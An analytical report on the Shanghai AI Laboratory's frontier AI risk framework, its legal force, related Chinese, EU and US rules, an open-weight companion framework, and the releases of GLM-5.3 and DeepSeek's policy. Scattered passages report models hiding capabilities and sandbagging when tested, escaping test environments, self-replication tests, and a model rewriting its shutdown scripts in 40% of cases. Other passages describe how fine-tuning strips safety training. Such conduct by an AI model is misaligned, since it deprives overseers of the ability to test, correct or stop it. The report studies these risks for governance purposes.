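Colville's best example is red teaming, which the companies had promised to do in December 2024. Under the national standard on generative AI, developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and should update it at least monthly. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the standard's list of risks. An organisation involved in drafting the standard helped write sample questions that treat the advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to the state. Ten of the seventeen companies behind the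 December pledge had contributed to the standard, so they presumably knew what officials would take "red teaming" to mean.

Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek produced stock statements about the government's good work. Alibaba's model listed some programmes but added similar praise. One question is a small test, although nobody seriously disputes that Chinese models censor their output.

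This is a strong argument against reading too much into the pledge. It is weaker against the laboratory's tests, which Colville doesn't discuss. The team published what it did, which included measuring whether a model could exploit a software flaw or copy itself to another machine. The laboratory has worked on both this kind of testing and censorship, having helped to draft TC260's content rules.

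More fundamentally, Colville argues that a state that uses AI to control what people read is itself one of the dangers. Anyone who accepts this will not be reassured that the same state also worries about biological weapons. The framework does not address this objection, because none of its red lines concerns what a government might do with a model.

#### Growth comes first

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which the standards committee TC260 issued in September 2026 under the guidance of the internet regulator, names promoting AI innovation as the first priority. China Media Project argues in another article that, lower down the hierarchy, the economic goals of companies and provinces often override safety in practice.

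The usual reply is that other governments put growth first too. Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 conference called for faster progress on safeguards against loss of control. The podcast's host compared it with a speech that the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, had given in Europe, and thought Xi sounded more hawkish on safety. This is a fair answer to anyone who holds China to a standard that no large country meets, but it doesn't show that China meets that standard.

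Concern about severe risks has grown within official documents that still put growth first. The TC260 text warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that its speed and direction may escape human prediction and control. Sheehan and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), found that the 2025 version combined an "unwavering focus" on content with new attention to the misuse of AI for weapons. In *Chinese AI*, an earlier episode of The Cognitive Revolution with Concordia AI's founder Brian Tse, the host pointed out that China requires tests before consumer products are released, which is more than American law required at the time.

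The Chinese government has even slowed AI down when it saw a reason to. According to the podcast, it kept companies from launching chatbots for about six months in 2023 while it wrote its standards. Early in 2026 it moved quickly to restrict OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, at government agencies and state-owned enterprises. Zhang and colleagues report that the authorities cited data security, and that the national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand its user and delete important information. The government's concerns were mostly about content in 2023 and data in 2026. Delaying a model because it had done too well on a biological weapons test would be much stronger evidence that China takes severe risks seriously.

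### Coverage of the framework itself

Detailed criticism of the framework and press coverage of its launch are hard to find in either English or Chinese. Clark wrote about the tests, Colville about the pledge and the content standard, and AI Frontiers mostly about the association. Zhang and colleagues describe the framework in two paragraphs but don't criticize it. Test results for well-known models were probably more newsworthy than a procedure that no company had yet promised to follow.

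Chinese coverage a year later was not much more informative. On 19 July 2026, Sina's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026) reported that a forum at that year's conference had released five "landmark" results on AI safety, which together formed a complete system for managing it. The article does not name the framework or assess any of the results. TMTPost (2026) ran the same text under the same headline, crediting it to CCTV News, the state broadcaster, so the two articles are one announcement.

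Commentators who mention the framework sometimes make it sound stronger than it is. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), cites it as evidence that both countries want developers to test models before release. The commentary says the laboratory "requires" such tests, but the framework is a guideline and can only recommend them. The commentary's American example, an executive order on early government access to models, is also voluntary.

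Because there are so few independent reviews, outside observers rely heavily on Concordia AI's own figures. The figure of three developers in thirteen comes from its survey, and the podcast relies on its database of research papers and its ratings of 47 models. Not all of these figures are favorable to China, which is a reason to trust them.

### Have foreign safety institutes adopted the risk analysis report?

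The boldest claim about the project's reception is on Zhou Bowen's faculty page at Tsinghua University. According to the entry for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, dated 26 August 2026, "international AI safety institutions" have adopted the work and later research has cited it.

The claim about citations is easy to believe, but the one about adoption is unconfirmed, because the entry names no institution and doesn't explain what adopting a test report would involve. An institute might have reused some of the tests, taken over the thresholds or merely put the report on a reading list. The entry also doesn't clearly distinguish the report from the framework, so it's unclear which was supposedly adopted.

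Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Shao Jing, one of the report's technical leads, and Xu Jia, also of the laboratory, among its participants. This is evidence of contact, but it doesn't show that Singapore AISI adopted the laboratory's work. People from Anthropic, Alibaba and CAICT are also listed. Inspect is a clearer case of adoption, but it is a foreign institute's tool that the Shanghai laboratory used.

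The phrase might also refer to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which calls itself a counterpart to the foreign institutes. The claim would then be true but mean little, since Zhou helps lead the association and his laboratory belongs to it. People use faculty pages to list their achievements, and this claim would be much more convincing if the page named an institute and linked to the document in which that institute used the report.

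## Whether the framework binds anyone

No law, contract or signature seems to oblige any developer to follow the Shanghai framework. That doesn't quite settle the matter, because a document can bind people in at least five ways, and some of them don't need a legislature. Suppose a company's rule is that it won't release a coding model that can break into more than three of twenty practice networks. The rule could bind the company in any of these ways:

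- By law: a statute contains the limit, and a regulator fines the company for ignoring it.
- By contract: a bank that buys the model has the limit written into the purchase agreement, and can sue if the company breaks it.
- As a public promise: the company publishes the limit. It can change its mind, but customers, staff and journalists will be able to point out that it did.
- As an internal rule: the chief executive orders the engineers to apply the limit. An engineer who ignores the order may lose their job, though the chief executive can also withdraw it.
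- As an expected standard: most companies in the business have a similar limit. After a serious attack, a regulator or a judge asks why this company had none.

A text can move from one category to another, as when a new law obliges companies to follow the policies they have published.

### Wording, signatures and penalties

According to Concordia AI, the framework "serves as a guideline for general-purpose AI model developers". Neither of its authors can make it law. The rules for public AI services in China come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, although the laboratory's state backing might make the framework look official to a foreign reader. Zhang and colleagues discuss the framework under self-governance, next to the industry's pledges. The published descriptions mention no fine for ignoring it and no duty to report test results or accidents to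 the authorities.

Developers don't sign anything to use the framework, so using it creates no contract. A buyer could still write it into one. A hospital, for instance, might require its supplier to show that a model is in the green zone for cyber offence. The contract would also have to specify who runs the tests and which scores count, because the framework leaves both to the developer. For an open-weight model, the obvious contract is the licence, but Tse and colleagues note that a licence's restrictions on use don't reliably survive when somebody modifies the model and uploads the new version.

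The laboratory doesn't seem to have publicly committed to following the framework, for instance by promising not to release any of its own models that land in the red zone. It still uses the framework for research, and updated its test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in February 2026. But testing a model doesn't commit the laboratory to withholding it if it does badly. Concordia AI has no frontier models, so it has none to make such a commitment about.

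Z.AI is a harder case because three of its staff contributed to the companion for open-weight models, which recommends measures to developers and invites others to build on it. Helping to write recommendations is a weaker commitment than promising to follow them. Voluntary use of the framework would also not show that companies are required to follow it.

A promise from the laboratory would have had limited force anyway. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI), never published the safety framework they had promised. Companies that do publish a policy can also weaken it later. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. METR's policy director worried that,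 without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually with nobody warning of it. Still, people could criticise Anthropic for the change because its earlier promise was in writing, and the laboratory has made no comparable written promise.

Within a company, the framework has only the force the company gives it. The committees and boards in version 2.0 exist only where a company sets them up. The laboratory may have privately ordered its own engineers to follow the framework, but outsiders would have no way of knowing about the order or its withdrawal.

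### The claim that the laboratory "requires" tests

The laboratory can't stop DeepSeek or Alibaba from releasing an untested model, so the GCSP commentary's claim that the laboratory "requires" tests before release is not true of the industry.

The claim is more accurate as a description of the procedure. A developer that chose to follow the framework would have to test its model before release, since it couldn't otherwise place the model in a zone. But the obligation would come from the developer's own decision. Zhang and colleagues use the verb "recommends" for the same step.

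The mistake is easy to make in an article that discusses very different documents together. The same passage mentions the EU's AI Act, which is law, and a policy that G42, an Emirati company, wrote for itself. According to a later passage, China's "frameworks" require companies to report serious incidents quickly. Chinese regulations do require some incident reporting, but TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is voluntary. The article first appeared on the Forbes website, and GCSP disclaims responsibility for its accuracy.

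China requires companies to test public AI services before release, but so far no Chinese rule seems to require the laboratory's kind of test.

### What binds Chinese developers

| Document | Force | Overlap with the Shanghai framework's risks |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI (August 2023) | Binding regulation | Small: mainly values, discrimination and individual rights |
| GB/T 45654-2025 (April 2025) | Recommended standard that supports the Interim Measures | Small: 31 risks, mostly to do with content, fairness and reliability |
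| Cybersecurity Law (amended October 2025) | Binding law | General wording on monitoring and assessing AI risks |
| TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and 3.0 (September 2025 and 2026) | Non-binding guidance | Large: weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Industry commitments (revised July 2025) | Public promise by 22 companies | Unclear: misuse in undefined "high-risk scenarios" |

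The binding documents mostly deal with risks other than those in the framework, which are covered only by non-binding documents. A Chinese company could therefore comply with every rule in the table without ever testing whether its model helps people make a biological weapon.

#### The registration rules

The Interim Measures bind developers most firmly, since Article 17 makes registration and the security assessment compulsory. However, they apply to services for the public. A model that a company uses only internally can fall outside them, although an AI system that deceives its overseers might first do damage during internal use.

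GB/T 45654-2025 has less formal authority, since the "T" marks a standard as recommended, but it probably has more force in practice than that label suggests. It explains what passing the compulsory assessment involves. The company needs documents showing that it used acceptable training data, followed the rules for labelling the data, and has a sound plan for monitoring the service. The model must then pass tests for the 31 risks. Regulators have come to expect companies to use the standard, and a company that ignored it would have to convince them in some other way.

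TC260 considered covering more severe dangers in a draft of February 2024, 17 months before the Shanghai framework came out. It told companies to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI, and mentioned models that copy themselves, write malicious software or make biological or chemical weapons. These dangers are close to three of the laboratory's seven test areas. According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the 31 categories in the April 2025 standard tests for such capabilities.

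The amended Cybersecurity Law is binding, but its new language on AI is broad. It covers risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight, and encourages using AI to defend networks. A regulator could perhaps use this language to require testing for dangerous capabilities, but the law doesn't set a threshold at which a developer has to stop.

#### TC260's framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the nearest official equivalent in subject matter, and it is explicitly not law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes version 2.0 as non-binding guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reproduces the official announcement, which calls that version a "technical document" of the committee. Version 2.0 is more practical than version 1.0, which was more of a declaration of principles. It has over thirty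 measures for different stages of a model's life, including making sure that developers can return to an earlier version of a model when something goes wrong.

Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 prepared it with research institutes and companies, under the CAC's guidance. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says "the Chinese government" issued it. This wording is understandable given the regulator's role, but it makes the text sound more like an order than it is.

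The new version overlaps even more with the laboratory's test areas. TC260 warns that models may take control of systems without permission, deceive their testers and hide their capabilities. It describes models that deliberately did worse after noticing they were being tested, which the laboratory would call sandbagging. It also describes models that broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems, which involves both cyber offence and loss of control.

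TC260 grades a risk by where people use the AI system, how intelligent the system is and how widely people use it. The first two criteria correspond roughly to the deployment environment and enabling capability in E-T-C analysis. No criterion covers the threat source, so the grading distinguishes less clearly than E-T-C analysis between a criminal misusing a model and a model going wrong by itself. TC260 also calls for research into commonly agreed rules for catastrophic AI risks, which suggests it doesn't think such rules exist yet.

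None of these Chinese documents seems to rely on the Shanghai framework. The Interim Measures and the April 2025 standard came out too early to cite it. The preface to TC260's version 3.0 lists the committee's two earlier versions as its basis and otherwise thanks unnamed institutes and companies. Influence in the other direction is easier to find, because Tse and colleagues cite TC260 several times. For example, they use its version 2.0 to argue that model providers and open-source communities should agree on rules and tell users which uses are forbidden.

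#### The revised industry commitments

The industry commitments are more binding than the Shanghai framework because companies have signed them, which makes them a public promise. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An Xin, and the telecoms company ZTE joined the original seventeen signatories.

The first five promises stayed the same. The sixth, on frontier safety research, now also covers preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk scenarios. A seventh promise commits the companies to international safety discussions and to sharing good practice in identifying, assessing and reducing risks.

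The sixth promise might refer to biological weapons or large cyberattacks, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but it's so vague that a company could keep it by assessing financial fraud instead. The organisers also launched a website with 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI found them fairly generic, with little about what any particular company does. A reader therefore can't easily tell whether a signatory is keeping its word, so the public promises lose most of their force.

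#### Could regulators come to expect it?

This is the most plausible way for the Shanghai framework to gain some force. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, described how it works for TC260's document in a television interview that appears in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said that version 3.0 isn't mandatory, but that regulators can measure companies against it, and that a company that follows it voluntarily may also earn more trust from its customers.

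The Shanghai framework has some of what it would need to serve as a yardstick. It is more specific than TC260's document about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, and the laboratory has ties to the people who write standards. TC260 listed it among the drafters of its earlier requirements for generative AI. A Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center helped draft TC260's April 2025 standard, as did companies such as Baidu and Alibaba Cloud.

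The CAC already has criteria drawn up under its own guidance, so it has little reason to adopt someone else's. A judge who wanted to know how a careful developer behaves would also look at what developers do, and a guideline is weak evidence of that until companies follow it. Individual ideas, such as early-warning thresholds, seem more likely to enter TC260's documents, without credit to the Shanghai framework.

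### Where the law now covers companies' frameworks

California's SB 53 makes frontier safety frameworks binding without lawmakers writing them. It requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold, and then to follow that framework. Under this law, the company with the twenty practice networks would still choose its own limit of three. But once it had published that limit, if a model broke into six, releasing it without the promised safeguards could be illegal.

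New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

The European Union combines a binding law, the AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice. The Act binds companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies that don't sign the code must show by other means that they meet the Act's obligations, and signing isn't conclusive proof that a company meets them. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

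| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and code of practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law enforces | Publishing a framework, following it and reporting incidents | Much the same, from January 2027 | The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk |
| What stays with the company | Where to set its thresholds | Where to set its thresholds | Whether to sign the code or show compliance in another way |
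| Time to report an incident | 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury; otherwise 15 days | 72 hours | Under the code, two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

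The American laws are strict about developers' honesty but give them wide freedom over what their frameworks say. A company with very high thresholds might comply easily, because it would rarely have to act. The fines are also small for a developer with revenue in the billions, and there is no comprehensive federal law. Still, a Californian developer runs a legal risk if it quietly drops a safeguard it promised, while a developer in Shanghai runs no such risk by departing from the Shanghai framework.

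The EU code sets stricter standards for what a framework contains. Under the code, companies should define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, include at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models will reach it. The four main risks it covers are attacks with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which closely match the subjects of the Shanghai framework's red lines.

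The match could matter to Chinese companies because the AI Act also applies to foreign developers that put models on the European market. A Chinese developer might therefore need something like a frontier safety framework in Europe before it needs one at home. Releasing the model's weights wouldn't necessarily exempt it. Tse and colleagues point out that providers of open models with systemic risk must still evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. Anyone who modifies such a model enough to significantly change its capabilities or risks can become its legal provider.

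The Shanghai framework would be a reasonable starting point for such a company, but its red lines are outcomes, so the company would have to add measurable capability levels. A template from METR (2025), a sample framework for an imaginary developer, fits this purpose better. METR based it mainly on the safety chapter of the EU code and released it for anyone to copy. It has no more legal force than the Shanghai framework, and METR warns that it may not fully satisfy the code, but a developer that completes it has done much of the work that a regulator will ask for.

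### The proposal to make frameworks compulsory in China

Zhang and colleagues want the Chinese government to require frontier safety frameworks through the registration system it already has. Their proposal would add two things to what a company must do before it offers a model to the public:

1. Along with its papers on training data and monitoring, the company would file a frontier safety framework. It would have to name several dangerous capabilities beyond what the current model can do, and the safeguards that the company would introduce if a later model reached them.
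2. Along with the tests for the 31 existing risks, the model would have to go through tests for catastrophic ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that regulators might use the laboratory's own set of tests and have companies report the results.

Under this plan, the laboratory's tests could become compulsory while the Shanghai framework remained optional. Each company would write its own framework and could borrow from the Shanghai one. The government could let companies choose their thresholds, as California does, or prescribe safeguards for particular levels of danger.

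#### The four phases of an emergency

The argument for the proposal rests on the way China already prepares for disasters. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases, and Zhang and colleagues assign measures for AI to each:

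- Prevention and preparedness: developers set thresholds and plan safeguards before they need them. They share information about threats and agree with the authorities on how to communicate in a crisis.
- Monitoring and early warning: developers test their models regularly and watch for suspicious requests. Companies that rent out computing power look for signs that a model is copying itself onto their machines.
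- Response and rescue: the developer fixes the fault, or restricts or withdraws the model, and informs the authorities. Google did something like this on a small scale in February 2024, when it stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people.
- Recovery and reconstruction: investigators find out what went wrong without looking for someone to punish. The developer changes its policy and rehearses for the next time.

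A frontier safety framework mostly belongs in the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a building code that prevents fires rather than a fire escape. The Shanghai framework's yellow line serves the same purpose as the early warning in the second phase.

TC260 used the same four phases in its emergency guidelines for generative AI, issued in September 2025 after a December 2024 draft. The guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and ask companies to prepare for emergencies in advance. An official who already works with them wouldn't find a framework with thresholds and planned responses very strange.

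The analogy with natural disasters is weaker on measurement. Seismologists have instruments that detect earthquakes, while AI developers still disagree about what a good score on a biology test means. Some models also deliberately underperform on tests, a problem that doesn't arise in measuring earthquakes.

#### What stands against it

Politics may be the largest obstacle. Geopolitechs describes a government that has become much more cautious about AI rules after its earlier enthusiasm. The CAC hasn't hurried to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and exerts its influence through TC260's yearly updates instead. The State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but none had passed when Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026. They also cite research showing that the government is the industry's regulator, investor, supplier and customer.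 A strict rule could therefore cost both the state and the companies money.

The government has been cautious about binding rules but hasn't ruled them out. Amending the registration standard would be easier than passing a law, and Zhang and colleagues cite scholarship on how Chinese AI rules often begin as guidance and later become binding. Some people in the industry also want clearer law. An article in *Science*, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, praised China's rules for being friendly to innovation and openness but called for a single AI law to make them more consistent.

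A mandate would also rely heavily on tests that aren't ready for that use. If regulators had adopted the laboratory's preliminary threshold for persuasion in July 2025, they would have had to demand stronger safeguards for much of the market or grant exceptions. Regulators could first collect results without attaching consequences to them, to learn which tests work before a company's product depends on them.

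Using the laboratory's tests could also be unfair, because the laboratory builds its own models and would be helping to set tests that both it and other developers must take. TC260 or another public body could take over the tests, but it would need people who understand them, and many of those people probably work at the laboratory or at the companies.

Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that thresholds work only for dangers that somebody has foreseen and can measure. They add that a company that checks itself may hide bad results, while a government that does the checking may insist on rigid rules that soon go out of date. Their plan combines both kinds of checking, so it could have both problems.

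Another weakness is that registration happens shortly before a service opens to the public. That is a sensible time to catch a model that would help criminals, but it's late for one that might escape its developer's control during training or be stolen from the company's servers. A rule covering these dangers would have to apply during development, as the Shanghai framework's procedure does, and regulators would need to see what companies are doing much earlier than they do now.

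The smallest version of the proposal would avoid most of these difficulties. TC260 could restore the warning from its February 2024 draft and require companies to report how they tested for self-replication, malicious software and weapons. Regulators could do this without choosing thresholds or waiting for a new law.

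## Who has used the framework

Naming the Shanghai framework in a footnote costs an organisation nothing, while holding back a finished model because of it could cost a company a lot of money. It helps to separate four degrees of use:

- Citing: a report or policy names the framework and perhaps borrows a definition.
- Testing: somebody takes the list of dangers to test for from the framework, and ideally puts each model in a zone.
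- Writing a policy: a developer turns the red lines or the zones into rules for its own models.
- Changing a release: a developer delays, restricts or cancels a model because of those rules.

By early December 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory had tested many models in the framework's risk areas, and one large Chinese developer, DeepSeek, had reportedly referred to the framework in a company policy. No developer seems to have said publicly that it changed a release because of the framework. A document that lists similar dangers didn't necessarily draw on the framework, because almost every such list includes cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

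### The authors' own tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory finished testing for version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* on 31 January 2026. That version covers 13 models, including eight from six Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Z.AI). The only Chinese models in the first edition came from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

The team made several tests harder. It added 17 scenarios to its cyberattack test, and in a new self-replication scenario it repeatedly threatened to terminate the model. It also studied agents that build up their own memory and tools, and found that safety reminders gave only superficial protection against the bad habits they picked up. In another experiment, flawed examples making up 1–5% of the data made models dishonest on unrelated subjects. Much of the new work is about remedies. With one of them, models changed their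 opinions up to 62% less under persuasion.

The tests follow the framework's list of dangers, but the zones have become less prominent. They were the main result in 2025, but the abstract and introduction of version 1.5 don't assign any. Neither edition lists any of the laboratory's own models among those tested, so the reports don't show whether the laboratory assigns zones to the models it releases. A zone in a model's release notes would be enough to show that it does.

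Concordia AI runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models from many developers and gives them risk scores. According to an early summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest score on record rose within a year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Scores for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models were consistently low.

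The second version of the platform followed on 19 July 2026, at the World AI Conference. In August, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in a headline that risk scores had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a "key threshold". The headline doesn't specify whether this was one of the framework's yellow lines or a threshold on Concordia AI's own scale, so it isn't clear whether the platform uses the framework.

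Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November, matches the framework more closely. It covers the same five areas as version 2.0's red lines: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned the test for a fee agreed in advance, but Concordia AI designed and ran it, and DeepSeek could not veto the findings. In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and proprietary models. For example, it could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't complete an attack on a live target by itself. The published summary doesn't assign the model to a zone either.

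### The companion for open-weight models

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026 is the most extensive guideline known to build on the Shanghai framework. Tse and colleagues, five of them from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI, examined what still works at each of the Shanghai framework's six stages when the developer no longer controls the model. They limited their companion framework to open-weight models near the frontier in dangerous areas, to avoid burdening the rest.

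#### Why the yellow-zone tools fail

Version 2.0's identity checks, filters and customer oversight work only while every request passes through the developer's computers. Once a company publishes the weights, a user can run the model on a rented machine without an identity check or a server filtering requests, and the company can't see where the model is running or recall it.

The only protection that comes with the weights is the model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid that training, and an attacker could get the model itself to write the examples. Methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model aren't much more robust, since researchers have defeated some of the best by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Users can also weaken the safety training by accident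 when they adapt a model to a harmless task. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

#### Lower thresholds

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a line at a lower level of capability than a proprietary one. They reach this through the framework's E-T-C analysis:

- Deployment environment: the model may end up in a hospital, a bank or somebody's bedroom, under any country's laws, so the developer can't assume that anyone will supervise it.
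- Threat source: the weights reach ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's, all at once. A professional team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download.
- Enabling capability: the developer has to consider what a well-resourced group could get out of the model by training it further. It should therefore try such an attack itself before release, and give auditors full access to the weights.

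The companion doesn't specify how much lower the thresholds should be, and its reasoning about capability is a little muddled. The general definition of C covers what any model can do without additional safeguards, but Tse and colleagues would let developers judge proprietary models with refusal training and monitoring on. A company that tests its proprietary models with the safeguards off would find a smaller gap in C, so most of the case for a lower threshold would depend on E and T.

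#### Societal resilience

The companion adds a fourth heading, R, for a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. Secure computer networks, public education about disinformation, and rules that make sellers of synthetic DNA check their orders all raise R. A model crosses a threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. The same model might therefore be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable next year, once hospitals have repaired their software.

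Open weights can raise R because defenders can run and adapt the models. For example, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used Z.AI's open GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after guardrails had stopped American models from helping.

Using R to decide whether to release a model is much harder. Published weights reach countries whose DNA sellers check orders and countries whose sellers don't at the same time, and Tse and colleagues don't explain whose resilience should count. There is also no benchmark for resilience, and a developer that wants to publish its weights can usually find some reason to be optimistic about the defenders.

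#### What each zone means for release

| Zone | What happens to the weights | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Full release | The risk stays acceptable even if others remove the safeguards |
| Yellow | Staged or restricted release, such as access for vetted researchers or through an API | The developer and the hosting platforms take extra measures |
| Red | The developer suspends or postpones release | A new evaluation; if the weights are already public, others have to help contain the harm |

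The hypothetical biology company that put its model in the yellow zone relied on a filter and identity checks. Under the companion, it could keep selling access with those safeguards in place while it evaluated whether to release the weights. To release them safely, it would need safeguards that still work after further training.

Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material out of the training data the most promising kind of safeguard. In recent studies, models trained this way resisted malicious retraining far better than models patched after training, and they performed no worse on unrelated tasks. However, a user can still give the model a dangerous document and ask for help with it. The company would also have to plan the filtering before training, because its finished model has already been trained on the material.

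Some of the remaining work falls to platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, which can check who downloads a model and watch for dangerous variants. Their view is also incomplete, since people can copy the files elsewhere.

The weakest part of the companion is its treatment of loss of control. Tse and colleagues left this off their list of risks because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, but they promised to add it if such evidence appeared. Concordia AI's own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro produced some evidence the same month. Without guardrails, the model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with them. Concordia AI urged caution in interpreting the results because the model often detected that it was being tested and had limited ability to copy or improve itself. The 40% figure is still more relevant to open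 weights, because the guardrails don't come with the download.

Those tests also fell short of the companion's advice on method. Concordia AI tested the model only through an API, while the companion recommends that, before an open release, testers have full access to the weights and attempt malicious retraining.

### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, three months before the companion came out, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 but delayed publishing its weights. Axios reported that the company wanted two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

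Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them grew faster than expected. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, compared with 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit such flaws, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks with a six-hour limit for each. Its predecessor solved 39, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293.

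Z.AI first let selected security partners try the model in controlled settings, then widened access through an API, and released the weights last. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written before the weights were available, lists prices for subscriptions and the API, and reports that Z.AI had already published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash. By 6 September the weights of the main model were on Hugging Face, along with 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones.

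This looks very much like the yellow zone in the companion, and Tse and colleagues use it as their example of a staged release. But they don't claim that either framework caused it. They give Z.AI's reason as "dual-use risks", meaning the same skills serve attackers and defenders. Axios and the model card don't mention the framework. The release came before the companion, which Z.AI's staff helped write, so the release may have influenced the companion rather than the other way round. But version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework had been out since July, and Z.AI may have consulted it privately.

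The delay was unusual, whatever prompted it. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, Z.AI was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly justify delaying the release of model weights on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

It's less clear what the two weeks achieved. Once the weights were public, anyone could use them for anything, so E and T ended up much as they would have been if the weights had been released on the first day. Z.AI could have improved C by retraining the model, or R by helping defenders fix flaws before attackers got the model. There is some evidence that it helped defenders, though two weeks is a short time to fix widely used software. According to Axios, the company said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity,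 and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

Z.AI also announced the length of the delay before it had finished the tests. If a test is supposed to decide whether a release goes ahead, nobody can know the release date in advance. Z.AI may have been ready to extend the delay, but the *GLM-5.3* model card contains no safety-test results and no zone, so an outsider can't tell whether the model passed or was released because the two weeks had ended.

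OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought that publishing such models would probably speed up cyberattacks. OpenAI competes with Z.AI, but his worry isn't silly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions some evidence against it. In July, American and British government testers found that Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack in 41 tasks, while the best proprietary models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in 20 on average. But on Z.AI's own run of that benchmark, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 only 32.2%, so the reassuring result may not apply to GLM-5.3.

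### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek has come closest to basing a company policy on the framework. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its systemic-risk policy, which refers to the red-line categories of version 2.0, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

It's hard to judge how much DeepSeek took from the framework. DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which fits the Shanghai red lines but also resembles the European Union's code of practice. Its use of the term "systemic risk" is closer to the European usage. In the Shanghai framework, the term means the harm that comes from a whole society's use of AI, while 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) shows that DeepSeek treats it as another name for frontier risk.

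DeepSeek also has tiers of its own instead of green, yellow and red zones. It rates each model separately in the four areas:

| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Standard procedure |
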